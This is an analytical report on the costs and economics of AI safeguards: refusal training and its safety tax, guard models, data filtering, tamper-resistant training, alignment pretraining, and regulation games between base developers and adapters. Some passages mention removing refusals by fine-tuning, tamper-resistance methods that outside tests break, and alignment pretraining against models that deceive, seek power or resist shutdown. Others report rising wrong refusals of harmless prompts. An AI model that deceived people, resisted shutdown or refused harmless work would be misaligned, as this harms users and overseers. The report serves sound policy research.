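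Safety training reduced some abilities more than others. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it doubled the score on a test of refusing harmful requests, from 45% to 90%. General knowledge hardly changed (73.5% to 72.0%), but the score for following precise instructions fell from 64% to 57%, then to 52% after a second round of safety training. A developer that checked only general knowledge would have concluded that the training had little effect on usefulness.

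A common remedy is to mix general examples into the safety training so that the model keeps its other skills. In this experiment, adding those examples more than doubled the training time, to 4 hours 5 minutes. The score for following instructions fell further, to 53%, and the model refused fewer harmful requests.

Sun and colleagues had more success with a geometric method. Suppose g is the direction in which safety training would change the weights, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradients of the model's error on a few general skills. A small change Δθ to the weights alters the error on skill i by approximately the inner product ⟨gᵢ, Δθ⟩. If that product is zero, the skill should be roughly unaffected. The method therefore removes from g the part that overlaps with the skill gradients:

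g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the skill gradients. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the method recalculates U regularly.

Training took 2 hours 56 minutes, which adds about $30, again assuming eight chips. The model scored 87% on the refusal test and 63% on following instructions, close to its original 64%. However, safety training had lowered its accuracy on deliberately altered text from 78% to 69%, and that accuracy barely recovered. The method protects the skills a developer thinks to measure, which in this case were only two.

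The tax also varies with the model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured it on five reasoning models. They started from *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains a model on refusals it writes itself instead of another model's. This training lowered a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five mathematics, science and programming tests from 51.7 to 44.3. The average for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 84.0 to 83.3. Size may not fully explain the difference, because another 8-billion-parameter model lost about two points.

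Fu and colleagues reduced these losses by changing how the model learns. The model answered harmful requests in its own way, while a frozen copy, instructed to refuse, assessed each token of the answer. Training then moved the model towards the copy's predictions, mostly at the few early tokens that determine whether it refuses or complies. The smaller Qwen model now averaged 48.0. The larger one averaged 86.6, which is higher than before any safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, so by that definition the larger model had none. The training needed only two to four A100s, an older kind of chip.

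That definition omits wrong refusals, which remained a problem. Before safety training, the larger Qwen model refused 0.5% of the harmless prompts in one test. Afterwards it refused 14.9% with *ThinkSafe*'s method and 11.3% with the new one. The prompts came from a collection built for studying attacks, so these rates aren't comparable with the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged. Still, a customer-service company might care more about this increase than about a point or two on a mathematics test. Against an attacker that kept revising its prompts, the new method was less robust than *ThinkSafe*'s on three of the five models.

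Safety training may reduce a model's helpfulness more in other languages than in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open models with copies whose refusals had been disabled. Both versions answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English and five other languages, and another model picked the more helpful answer. The safety cost for a language was the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals won. It was higher for most of the other languages than for English, including some in which the safety training worked less well.

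Counting refusals would have missed much of this. On two of the three question sets, the safety-trained models refused only slightly more often than the copies, but their answers were less practical and less complete. A small loss of usefulness could also be misleading. One model seemed to lose little in some languages because its safety training had hardly taken effect in them. A developer adapting a supplier's model for a Korean or Thai product therefore can't rely on the loss the supplier measured in English.

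Together, the 2026 measurements don't support treating the safety tax as fixed. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several other ways to reduce it, including better training examples and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. All of these reduce how much reasoning ability a model loses when it is trained to refuse, but that doesn't show the refusals would survive deliberate tampering.

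### Tamper-resistant training

*Deep Ignorance* considered comparing its filter with TAR, the tamper-resistant method discussed earlier, but decided against it because of TAR's "computationally expensive and delicate nature". This is direct evidence that cost can put people off a safeguard, even a team with a $476,000 computing contract. Cost was not the only reason, as the paper also cites earlier findings that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

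The extra computing comes from the simulated attacks. If the developer simulates k steps of an attack before each protective update, that update takes roughly k + 1 times as much computing as an ordinary one. With 50 simulated steps, the $49 refusal-training run would cost about $2,500. PATCHER reduces the multiplier by reusing each recorded attack. The $2,500 estimate is only a rough guide, since real methods differ in how many updates they make and how much of the model they change. But even several times that amount would be small compared with the $53,000 cost of the model's original training.

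The cost of computing therefore seems a weak explanation on its own for avoiding these methods, at least for small models. It may matter more that the methods are "delicate", because a developer needs skilled staff to search for settings that work and then attack the result in many ways to check it. The safety tax can also be as severe as the one Hossain and colleagues measured for TAR, and few developers would release a model damaged that badly even if the training were free.

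### Alignment pretraining

Unlike the other techniques, alignment pretraining aims to make a model less inclined to deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. The developer adds training documents in which AI systems could do these things but behave well. This does not remove hazardous knowledge from the model.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, these documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. The model trained without the documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. Removing existing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31%. Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $68,000, but almost all of that was ordinary pre-training. The researchers also had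 other language models write about 11 billion tokens of documents, some depicting good behaviour and some bad, but the paper doesn't report what that cost.

Developers can get most of the benefit by training an existing base model further. The researchers did this with a billion tokens, half of them from new documents. After ordinary post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for one that had seen such documents throughout. The added stage, which they describe as the final 1% of base training, would cost less than $700. It also lowered average scores on seven general tests by only two percentage points, compared with four when the documents were present throughout.

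An adapter could use this method if the base model is available, but would have to repeat the post-training. It is uncertain whether the result counts as robust. The effect survived fine-tuning for harmless purposes but did not prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe examples. Choosing between two written options is also a much easier test than acting well over a long task.

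### Prices for three developers

Three imaginary developers make the prices easier to compare. The large closed developer trains a model with 700 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens and spends $1 billion a year on computing to serve its users. The small base developer trains a model like the one in *Deep Ignorance* and spends $1 million a year serving it. The adapter starts with a finished open-weight model of 7 billion parameters and spends $100,000 a year serving it.

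The prices for the large developer are based on the assumption that filtering costs rise in proportion to the amount of text and the cost of further training rises in proportion to model size. The prices exclude the cost of the developers' own staff.

| Technique | Large closed developer | Small base developer | Adapter | Other costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, 2025 design | $237 million a year | $237,000 a year | $23,700 a year | Up to 0.38 points more refusals; no protection for downloaded copies |
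| Guard model, 2026 design | $10 million a year, plus about $174,000 for testing | $10,000 a year, plus the same testing | $1,000 a year, plus the same testing | Flags 0.05% of traffic; needs access to the model's internal activity; no protection for downloaded copies |
| Data filtering | About $195,000, plus labelled examples | About $9,800, plus labelled examples | Impossible without retraining: about $53,000 for a small model, hundreds of millions for a leading one | Weaker answers on nearby subjects; fails if the prompt contains the hazardous text |
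| Refusal training, 10,000 examples | $5,000 to $11,000 | $50 to $110 | $50 to $110 | Variable safety tax; more wrong refusals; easy to undo by tampering |
| Tamper-resistant training, 50 simulated steps | About $250,000, with little benefit while the weights stay private | About $2,500 | About $2,500 | Safety tax can be severe; outside tests often break it |
| Alignment pretraining, added late | Up to 1% of training computation, plus documents | Up to $700, plus documents | Up to $700, plus documents and repeated post-training | Two-point safety tax; does not remove hazardous knowledge |

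Robust protection no longer has to be expensive to run. For a hosted service, the fall from 23.7% to about 1% removes most of the financial reason for a large developer to go without a strong guard model. This fall helps small developers less, because testing does not get cheaper with fewer users. The assumed $174,000 is less than 0.02% of the large developer's annual computing budget, but more than the adapter's entire budget. If cost pushes small companies towards weak guard models, it is probably the fixed cost of building and testing a good one.

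The small base developer can afford the computing for a filter. At $9,800, filtering adds 18% to the price of training its model, and with better engineering it might add only a few per cent. Expert labels are a bigger expense if nobody has published any for the subject. Biology already has a labelled collection, so if a small developer skips filtering there, the price of computing is unlikely to be the reason. The developer may instead lack the staff or worry about losing useful text.

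The price of filtering hardly matters to a developer that adapts an existing model, because any hazardous knowledge is already in the model. Filtering its own fine-tuning data would cost next to nothing but wouldn't remove that knowledge. Retraining even a small model would cost about five times as much as filtering its training data, and retraining a leading model isn't feasible. The developer's practical option is to choose a model whose training data somebody else has already filtered.

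Spending more on a safeguard doesn't reliably make it more robust, either. Tamper-resistant training costs perhaps fifty times as much as refusal training and still often fails in outside tests, while filtering can withstand far more tampering for less than a fifth of the cost of training. For open-weight models, the timing of an intervention seems to matter more than its cost.

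## Predicting a developer's choice from its size and its exposure to harm

Whether a developer buys a safeguard depends on more than the safeguard's price. A company that never pays for the harm its model causes may see even a cheap safeguard as a waste of money. A short calculation combines price, the developer's size and its exposure to harm.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a developer with Q users must choose between a robust safeguard and a superficial one. The robust safeguard costs F more to build and c more per user to run, but it prevents additional harm worth h per user. The developer bears a share s of that harm (from 0 to 1) through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

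Choosing the robust safeguard costs the developer an extra F + Qc and saves it Qsh. A developer that cares only about money therefore prefers the robust safeguard when

F < Q(sh − c)

If sh is larger than c, the developer breaks even at F/(sh − c) users. Otherwise, more users don't help, because the developer gains nothing from protecting each one. The running cost c can include the safety tax, such as revenue lost when customers leave because the model refuses too many harmless requests.

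Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robust safeguard costs $2 million more to build than the superficial one and prevents an extra $0.10 of harm per user. If it costs no more to run, a developer that bears all the harm breaks even at 20 million users, while one that bears a quarter of it needs 80 million. The table adds a case in which the robust safeguard also costs two cents more per user to run.

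| Share of harm the developer bears | Break-even with no extra running cost | Break-even with $0.02 extra running cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 million users | 25 million users |
| Half | 40 million | 67 million |
| A quarter | 80 million | 400 million |
| A fifth | 100 million | Never |
| None | Never | Never |

If the developer bears none of the harm, the condition becomes F < −Qc. The right-hand side is zero or negative, so no positive fixed cost can satisfy it, and cutting that cost from $2 million to $2,000 would make no difference. Even if the safeguard were free, the developer would be indifferent and would need some other motive to install it.

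Doubling a developer's share of the harm lowers its break-even point as much as halving the fixed cost if there is no running cost, and more if there is one. In the table's right-hand column, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm needs 400 million users to break even. Halving the fixed cost would reduce that to 200 million, while doubling the share would reduce it to 67 million.

The rule also separates the effects of size and openness. A small developer has a low Q. An open-weight developer probably has a low s, even if its model is as popular as gpt-oss-120b, because it has no fees to lose. Cheaper safeguards should therefore change the behaviour of small closed developers more than that of large open-weight ones. A small open-weight developer faces both obstacles, so removing one may not be enough to change its choice.

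A safeguard can cost far less than $2 million. If the $9,800 data filter described earlier prevented $0.10 of harm per user, it would pay for itself at 98,000 users, provided the developer bore all the harm. But nobody has measured how much harm a safeguard prevents per user, so the rule is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than a break-even point.

### Harm that does not grow with the number of users

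The rule assumes that harm adds up user by user. This is reasonable for bad advice or everyday fraud, but it describes biological weapons poorly, because one capable attacker is enough and may well choose a model that few other people use.

For harm of this kind, the relevant quantity is the total expected harm avoided, H, regardless of the number of users. The developer prefers the robust safeguard when F + Qc < sH. A small developer therefore has as much reason to pay for it as a large one, and slightly more if the safeguard has a running cost.

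Size matters again because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $50 billion. The expected harm avoided is $50 million, so a company that was fully liable and able to pay would spend $2 million on the safeguard. A company worth $5 million could lose at most $5 million, so its expected loss is only $5,000, and it would not rationally spend more than that. Strict liability would barely change its calculation unless it also had to carry insurance.

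Small developers may therefore underinvest in safeguards against catastrophe even when those safeguards are cheap, because they have few assets to lose. A subsidy would have to cover nearly the whole price to correct this.

### Whether compliance weighs most on small firms

The cost hypothesis assumes that safety obligations burden small firms the most. Older kinds of regulation have a longer record against which to test this assumption.

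*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023) estimates how much of their wage bills American firms spend on complying with government rules. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with records of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined.

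The burden rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Firms near the peak spent a share of wages about 47% greater than the smallest firms did and 18% greater than the largest, which implies that the largest firms spent a share roughly a quarter greater than the smallest. Trebbi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared firms within an industry and when they added the cost of equipment.

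They found evidence for two causes. Large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument. The specialists' share of that work is almost three times as high in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50. Small firms are also exempt from many American rules, which apply only above a certain size.

Only the savings from specialists apply easily to robust safeguards. A legislature can exempt a small firm from filing a report, but the firm's model can still be attacked. A small developer might therefore spend little on compliance and still find robust safeguards expensive.

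The study also leaves out much of what F represents. It covers only existing firms and does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them. If that cost stops someone from starting a firm, the firm never appears in the data. The number of employees is also an imperfect measure of an AI developer's size, since a laboratory with 50 staff may release a model that millions of people download.

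The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law in force since May 2018, is a closer parallel in some ways. It covers digital businesses, small as well as large, and requires technical protection along with paperwork. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored about 26% less data than the American firms and did about 15% less computing.

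Demirer and colleagues inferred the law's cost from this behaviour. If a firm cuts its data more than its computing and prices don't explain the difference, data must have become more expensive for it in some other way. On average, the law acted like a 22.4% increase in the cost of data. The increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest.

This cost grows with the amount of data a firm holds, so it is a running cost. The simplest version of the fixed-cost argument assumes that running costs per unit are the same for small and large firms. The GDPR results suggest that small firms may pay more for each unit of protection, perhaps because they have less expertise. The same could be true of small AI developers if they pay higher rates for computing or run their guard models less efficiently. They would then have a higher c as well as a lower Q in the break-even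 rule.

But the overall burden was small. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised total running costs by 0.6% for software firms and by less than 0.2% in services and manufacturing, because data is a modest part of most firms' spending. A cost can fall more heavily on small firms and still be too small to determine what they do. The study excluded multinationals and did not count one-off costs, which could be more of an obstacle for a new company.

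*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examines profits, which reflect one-off costs too. It compares firms outside the EU that sold different shares of their output to European consumers. Among technology firms, greater exposure to the law was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits and no significant change in sales. One-off expenses rose but ordinary operating expenses did not, and the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. This looks more like a fixed cost of adapting than a permanent burden.

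Frey and Presidente found that small firms lost more than large ones when size was measured by employees or total assets, but found no difference when it was measured by sales. Sales are probably the closest of these measures to Q, so the sales result fits the simple rule poorly. However, the data overrepresent large and productive firms, and Frey and Presidente warn against reading too much into the comparison.

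Their estimates also changed before publication. The 2022 working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, reported an 8% fall in profits across all firms and nearly twice that among small technology companies. In the published version, the average effect across all industries is not statistically significant. Anyone who cites the larger figures to argue that AI rules will severely harm small developers is relying on a superseded result.

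Small suppliers can also lose customers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Businesses that buy AI services might react to legal risk in the same way and choose a well-known supplier, whether or not its safeguards are better.

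CNIL, the French data protection regulator, cautions against generalising from such cases. Its paper *GDPR* (2025), written to prepare an academic conference, points out that most studies concern the digital economy or online advertising, where firms depend unusually heavily on personal data. It accepts that large companies find it easier to comply with the law. CNIL enforces the law in France and has an interest in showing that the law's costs are bearable, but its point about advertising is sound. An AI developer's exposure to a safety rule could be greater or smaller than an advertiser's exposure to a privacy rule.

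### Compliance in form only

Researchers who study organisations use the term "symbolic compliance" for meeting the visible requirements of a law without providing the protection it was meant to secure. For example, a firm may appoint a data protection officer and then ignore the officer's advice. An AI developer could similarly publish a high refusal score for a model whose refusals anyone can remove in minutes.

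If many firms comply only on paper, average spending on compliance will be lower than the cost of doing what the law intends, which complicates every estimate of compliance costs. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the economic studies of the GDPR and lists uneven compliance and enforcement among the main difficulties in interpreting them. Most of those studies found that the law harmed firms, but researchers could not always tell how fully the firms were obeying it.

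The European Commission has called for faster enforcement, and critics describe an "enforcement gap" between the law and what firms do. CNIL argues that a country cannot have both this gap and high compliance costs, but it could if conscientious firms pay a great deal while their competitors pay almost nothing. The argument is more useful as a warning that average spending could be low either because protection is cheap or because many firms have not bought it.

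Trebbi and colleagues found that lighter rules helped to explain why small firms spent less on compliance, but they found no sign that differences in enforcement did. They separated changes in the text of regulations from changes in agencies' enforcement budgets and staff, then traced how each affected firms of different sizes. They used this as an indirect test of whether small firms are the most likely to comply in form only because regulators inspect them less often. The study measured the wages of people doing compliance work, not whether that work protected anyone, so firms of every size may still comply superficially.

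Some evidence suggests that the threat of punishment changes attitudes. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021) interviewed 14 senior executives at six companies in the UK and Ireland and found that the prospect of GDPR fines had focused executives' attention and made the businesses more aware of privacy. This fits the idea that a developer responds to the share of harm it bears. But the sample is small, and executives may flatter their own firms.

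The break-even rule can include punishment. Let P be the penalty for having a superficial safeguard and d the chance that an inspector recognises it as superficial. The developer now prefers the robust one when

F < Q(sh − c) + dP

If a developer bears none of the harm and has no extra running cost, the first term on the right is zero. With a $20 million penalty and a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is not enough to justify a $2 million safeguard. The chance of detection would have to exceed 10%. If inspectors look only at refusal scores, the chance of detection, d, may be close to zero, and then even a very large penalty has little effect.

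Tampering tests and attempts by experts to evade the safeguards would raise d, but they cost more than a fixed list of harmful questions, so a regulator with little money is also tempted to choose the superficial option.

### How looser scrutiny can favour a newcomer

The break-even rule holds the number of users fixed, but in a competitive market a developer may lose users if a safeguard makes its model less useful. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) analyse how much training data a newcomer needs to match the performance of an established company that must meet a stricter safety standard.

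Each company starts with a set of unlabelled examples. It labels some with the answers best for performance and the rest with the answers best for safety. It then fits a linear regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of inputs. The more examples a company labels for safety, the safer its model becomes and the worse it performs. Each company maximises performance while keeping safety violations below the level at which its reputation would suffer. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume this level is lower for the established company, because the public and regulators watch it more closely.

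With unlimited data, the calculation is short. Let α be the fraction of examples that a company labels for performance, and let L measure how far apart the best answers for performance and for safety are. The model's performance error is (1 − α)²L and its safety error is α²L. If the established company must keep its safety error at or below τ, the highest α it can choose is √(τ/L). Its performance error is then

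G = (√L − √τ)²

The safety standard causes this error, G, so more data cannot reduce it. A newcomer with no safety standard labels every example for performance. Its error falls towards zero as its dataset grows, roughly in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is the number of examples and ν describes how quickly the model learns. A newcomer can therefore match a company that has infinite data once N reaches about G^(−1/ν), which is a finite number.

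The size of the advantage depends heavily on how strict the standard is. Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier research on language models. If a looser standard cut the share of examples the established company must label for safety from 20% to 10%, the company's performance error would fall to a quarter of its former size. Ignoring constant factors, the formula implies that the newcomer would then need about 59 times as much data as before to catch up.

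When the established company has a limited amount of data, the amount the newcomer needs depends on the size of the established company's dataset. If that dataset is small, the newcomer needs about as much data as the established company, and the looser standard brings little benefit. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows with the established company's dataset raised to the power 0.75. If the established company collects 16 times as much data, for example, the newcomer needs only eight times as much. Beyond that range the exponent is zero, so the newcomer's requirement stops growing and more data gives the established company no further protection from competition.

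The newcomer can have its own safety standard, provided it is looser. The newcomer needs more data as the two standards get closer, and halving the gap between the performance errors they impose increases the amount of data it needs at least sevenfold.

This gives small developers a reason to choose weaker safeguards even if robust ones cost nothing to build. They can attract a larger competitor's users by giving up less performance for safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out a dilemma for regulators, since closer scrutiny of dominant companies could make the market more competitive but also start a race to the bottom on safety.

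The size of the newcomer's advantage depends on the safety tax. The advantage disappears if the safest answers are also the most useful ones. If techniques with almost no tax become common, newcomers will gain less by going without them. The advantage may survive in subjects such as computer security, where customers have legitimate uses for answers that a cautious model would refuse.

Other assumptions limit the result. Data is the only resource that differs between companies, so the model leaves out the fixed cost of building and testing a safeguard. Every user chooses whichever AI model performs best overall, and nobody pays extra for safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues study whether a newcomer can enter the market, but not whether it can survive. They also leave out businesses that adapt and resell someone else's AI model. They assume that large companies face a stricter standard, which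 is plausible where laws set tougher duties for developers that use more computing power.

They also did not test the model against real developers' choices. GLM-5.2, the strong AI model that refused none of SaferAI's hazardous tasks, would fit its predictions, but the developer's indifference to safety could also explain that result. A better test would compare developers before and after they become prominent. If scrutiny drives their choices, their safeguards should improve as they attract attention, even if the price of safeguards stays the same.

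### What safety-minded staff can obtain

We have so far treated the developer as a single decision-maker that weighs costs against its own losses. Real companies also employ people who care about harm to others, some of whom have influence. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines what such people can achieve.

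In the safety-usefulness tradeoff model, a developer is willing to give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Usefulness means whatever the developer values, including speed and revenue. Within that limit, the people pushing for safety choose the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. They can get more safety by persuading the developer to give up more usefulness or by inventing techniques that reduce risk more for the same loss.

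Redwood Research describes two situations in which this works. In one, the company's leaders share the staff's concerns but feel rushed, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the leaders care less, but valued employees can bargain with them, for instance by threatening to leave. Employees are well placed to bargain because they understand the techniques and can check whether the company keeps its promises.

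On this view, a developer may adopt a safeguard that fails the break-even rule because its staff care about harm that the company doesn't bear. If staff have only a small allowance, a lower price could let them adopt a robust safeguard even though the company has no financial reason to want it.

A small safety budget can still lead to superficial safeguards, because many robust ones cannot be bought in small amounts. For example, a patch might cost $10,000 and reduce risk by 2%, while a robust safeguard costs $200,000 and reduces it by 60%. The robust safeguard reduces risk by 3% for every $10,000, so staff with $300,000 would choose it first. Staff with $50,000 could afford only the patch, even if they understood that the robust safeguard was better value. Fixed costs therefore put small developers at a disadvantage even when everyone involved wants to do the right thing.

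Large developers may also have more reason to spend on safety. Redwood Research argues that a rushed but reasonable developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it. It adds that this effect is weaker than it first appears, since advances spread to competitors through products and new hires. The argument also depends on the leaders being reasonable, and a large company under pressure from investors might use any lead to get further ahead.

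The model fails when the pressure comes from people who cannot judge which measures work. A company that wants to calm public criticism will choose whatever calms the public most cheaply. Outside assessors may focus on risks they can explain to their audience, and a law may require a particular measure that later proves ineffective. Redwood Research warns that the effort can then go into "safety theater", measures that look protective but do little. It therefore favours techniques that outsiders can verify even when the company isn't sincere.

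This is the problem of compliance in form only, seen from inside the company, and it limits what cheaper technology can do. A fall in the price of robust safeguards should lead to more of them when the pressure on developers is informed. But if the pressure is uninformed, a developer whose superficial safeguard already satisfies its critics has no reason to switch unless the robust one becomes cheaper than the superficial one.

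Redwood Research's essay is based on experience with AI companies and doesn't count how often staff get what they ask for. Its author expects both kinds of pressure to matter, but has become more interested in pushing companies towards larger sacrifices than in helping a few insiders implement techniques that require little from the company. This kind of bargaining also requires safety specialists the company wants to keep. A travel agency that adapts an open-weight model for its website probably employs none, so its safeguards will depend largely on what came with the model.

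## Dividing safety work between base developers and adapters

Many AI products are built by a base developer and then modified by an adapter, so the travel agency's dependence on its supplier is common. The break-even rule treats the two as a single developer, but in practice each can leave safety work to the other.

*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Laufer, Fast Company Middle East) gives the example of software that summarises doctors' clinical notes. The base developer decides how to train and safeguard the general model, while the medical software company decides how to fine-tune it, test it on clinical material and monitor its errors. The base developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the medical company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the general model.

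### A game with two firms

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses this situation as a game. The product's safety is a single number that starts at zero. The two firms first agree on how to share the revenue. The base developer then raises safety to a level x, and the adapter raises it further to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each further improvement costs a firm more than the last.

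If every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are

Base developer: y/2 − x²

Adapter: y/2 − (y − x)²

The calculation starts with the adapter, which moves last. Each extra unit of safety earns it 0.5. The cost of a further unit is twice the improvement it has already made, so it stops after adding 0.25, whatever the starting level. The base developer can predict this and also earns 0.5 from each extra unit, so it too stops at 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm nets 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

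Now suppose a regulator requires the adapter's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. This rule lowers safety, even though the product is already at 0.5, because it changes what would happen if the base developer invested nothing. Without the rule, the adapter would add only 0.25, and the base developer would earn 0.125, less than it earns by investing. With the rule, the adapter must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Reaching it costs about 0.240 and brings in 0.245, so the adapter stays, with a profit of about 0.005. The base developer can then earn 0.245 without spending anything, so it stops investing, and safety falls to 0.49.

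Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. Safety can fall by more than in this example. The base developer prefers to invest nothing when half the floor exceeds 0.1875, so it invests nothing under any floor above 0.375. A floor just above 0.375 would reduce safety by about a quarter, while a floor below 0.375 would change nothing.

The table compares this rule with three others, using the same formulas.

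| Minimum safety level | Base developer's contribution | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the adapter | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the base developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the base developer and 1 for the adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

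Floors on both firms double the original level of safety and raise each firm's profit to 0.25, which gives the largest combined profit the game allows. The firms could choose the same levels without a rule, but the base developer could not rely on the adapter to do its part. Once the base developer had raised safety to 0.5, the adapter would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1. Stopping at 0.75 would leave the base developer with 0.125, so it doesn't make the investment. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a commitment device because it holds both firms to an agreement neither could enforce alone. They suggest that this may be why some firms ask for regulation.

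A strict floor on the adapter alone also raises safety to 1. The adapter would lose money if it had to reach that level without help, so the base developer does just enough of the safety work to keep it in business and takes all the profit. The problem is therefore specific to weak rules for adapters, meaning rules set at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway. The headline of Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than this result because it doesn't limit the claim to rules for adapters.

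These figures are for a revenue split fixed at one half. In the worked example from Laufer and colleagues' proof, the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 floor, choosing the one that maximises their combined profit. Safety still falls to 0.49, but the base developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and earns 0.37, while the adapter earns nothing.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some floor that reduces safety, provided both firms receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the base developer's share is smaller. If the base developer receives a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 reduce safety.

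They also analyse a version in which the firms invest in both safety and performance. In one example with three adapters, a minimum safety requirement for the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total safety of all three. When they varied how much safety work raised or lowered the cost of performance work, a rule for the adapter alone consistently led the base developer to invest only in performance, leaving all the safety work to the adapter.

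That division of labour could be worse than it appears from the numbers, because in the game a unit of safety is equally good whichever firm supplies it. If a base developer dropped its data filter and the adapter could compensate only with more refusal training, the model's score on a refusal benchmark might fall only from 0.5 to 0.49, or not at all, even though the model had become much easier to misuse after tampering.

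### When adapters compete

Tsoy studies a market in which several adapters buy access to one base developer's model and compete for customers. Safety in this market comes from training data. The base developer first chooses how many safety examples to collect, then negotiates a fee with each adapter. The adapters then decide how many safety examples of their own to add, and finally how much to produce.

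An adapter's cost for each unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The base developer collects n examples and the adapter adds k. The base developer's examples are less relevant to the adapter's task, so they count as n^ρ examples, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The constant a covers the cost of production and of the accidents that would remain even with perfect training. The rest of the expression is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, which starts at b and falls as the data grows, at a rate that depends on β.

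An adapter keeps adding examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. If each example costs λ, and A measures how strongly the adapter's profit depends on its unit costs, the adapter adds

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The adapter has a target, K, for the total amount of useful data, and it buys whatever portion the base developer has not supplied.

Halving the price of safety data multiplies the target by 2^(1/(1+β)). If β is 1, the target rises by 41% and the cost of preventable accidents falls by 29%. If β is 0.5, so that each addition to the data prevents fewer accidents, the target rises by 59% but the cost of preventable accidents falls by only 21%. In both cases, this cost falls by a smaller percentage than the price of data.

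As a hypothetical example, suppose β is 1, an adapter's target is 10,000 examples, and the base developer's data is worth 4,000 of them, so the adapter buys the other 6,000. If the price halves for both firms, the target rises to about 14,100. The base developer's contribution stays the same, so the adapter buys all the extra examples, for a total of about 10,100. Its bill still falls by about 15%, so a firm can spend less on safety while its product becomes safer.

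If the price halves only for adapters, the base developer contributes less data, because its data now saves adapters less money. With ρ at 0.5, its contribution would fall from 4,000 examples to 2,000 and the adapter would buy about 12,100, so the total would still be about 14,100.

Cheaper data doesn't change what an adapter buys if the base developer already supplies more than the adapter would buy at the lower price. This can happen when the base developer has many customers, because one investment benefits all of them and each pays a little more for it. If the base developer supplied the equivalent of 20,000 examples in this case, the adapter would buy none at either price.

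### Why a base developer may do too little

Adapters in Tsoy's market bear the losses from accidents, so the base developer gains from safety only through higher fees. Because those fees are negotiated, the adapters keep part of the benefit of safety.

Suppose adapters pay by subscription and the base developer captures half of the gain from each agreement. With ρ at 0.5, the value of the data grows with the square root of its size, so the developer collects only a quarter as many examples as would maximise the industry's total profit. This smaller dataset is worth half as much to the adapters as the profit-maximising one. The adapters would collectively gain by paying for more examples, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for its competitors' benefit.

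Usage-based fees make the problem worse because they raise the cost of each unit an adapter produces, whereas a subscription does not affect its production decisions. With subscriptions, the base developer therefore earns more and invests more in safety.

Underinvestment by the base developer can waste money without making the product less safe. In the example, the base developer's contribution is worth 4,000 examples, when the ideal would be worth 8,000. The adapters still reach their target of 10,000, but each has to buy 4,000 more than necessary, so several firms pay separately for work the base developer could have done once. The product is less safe only if the ideal contribution would have exceeded the adapters' target.

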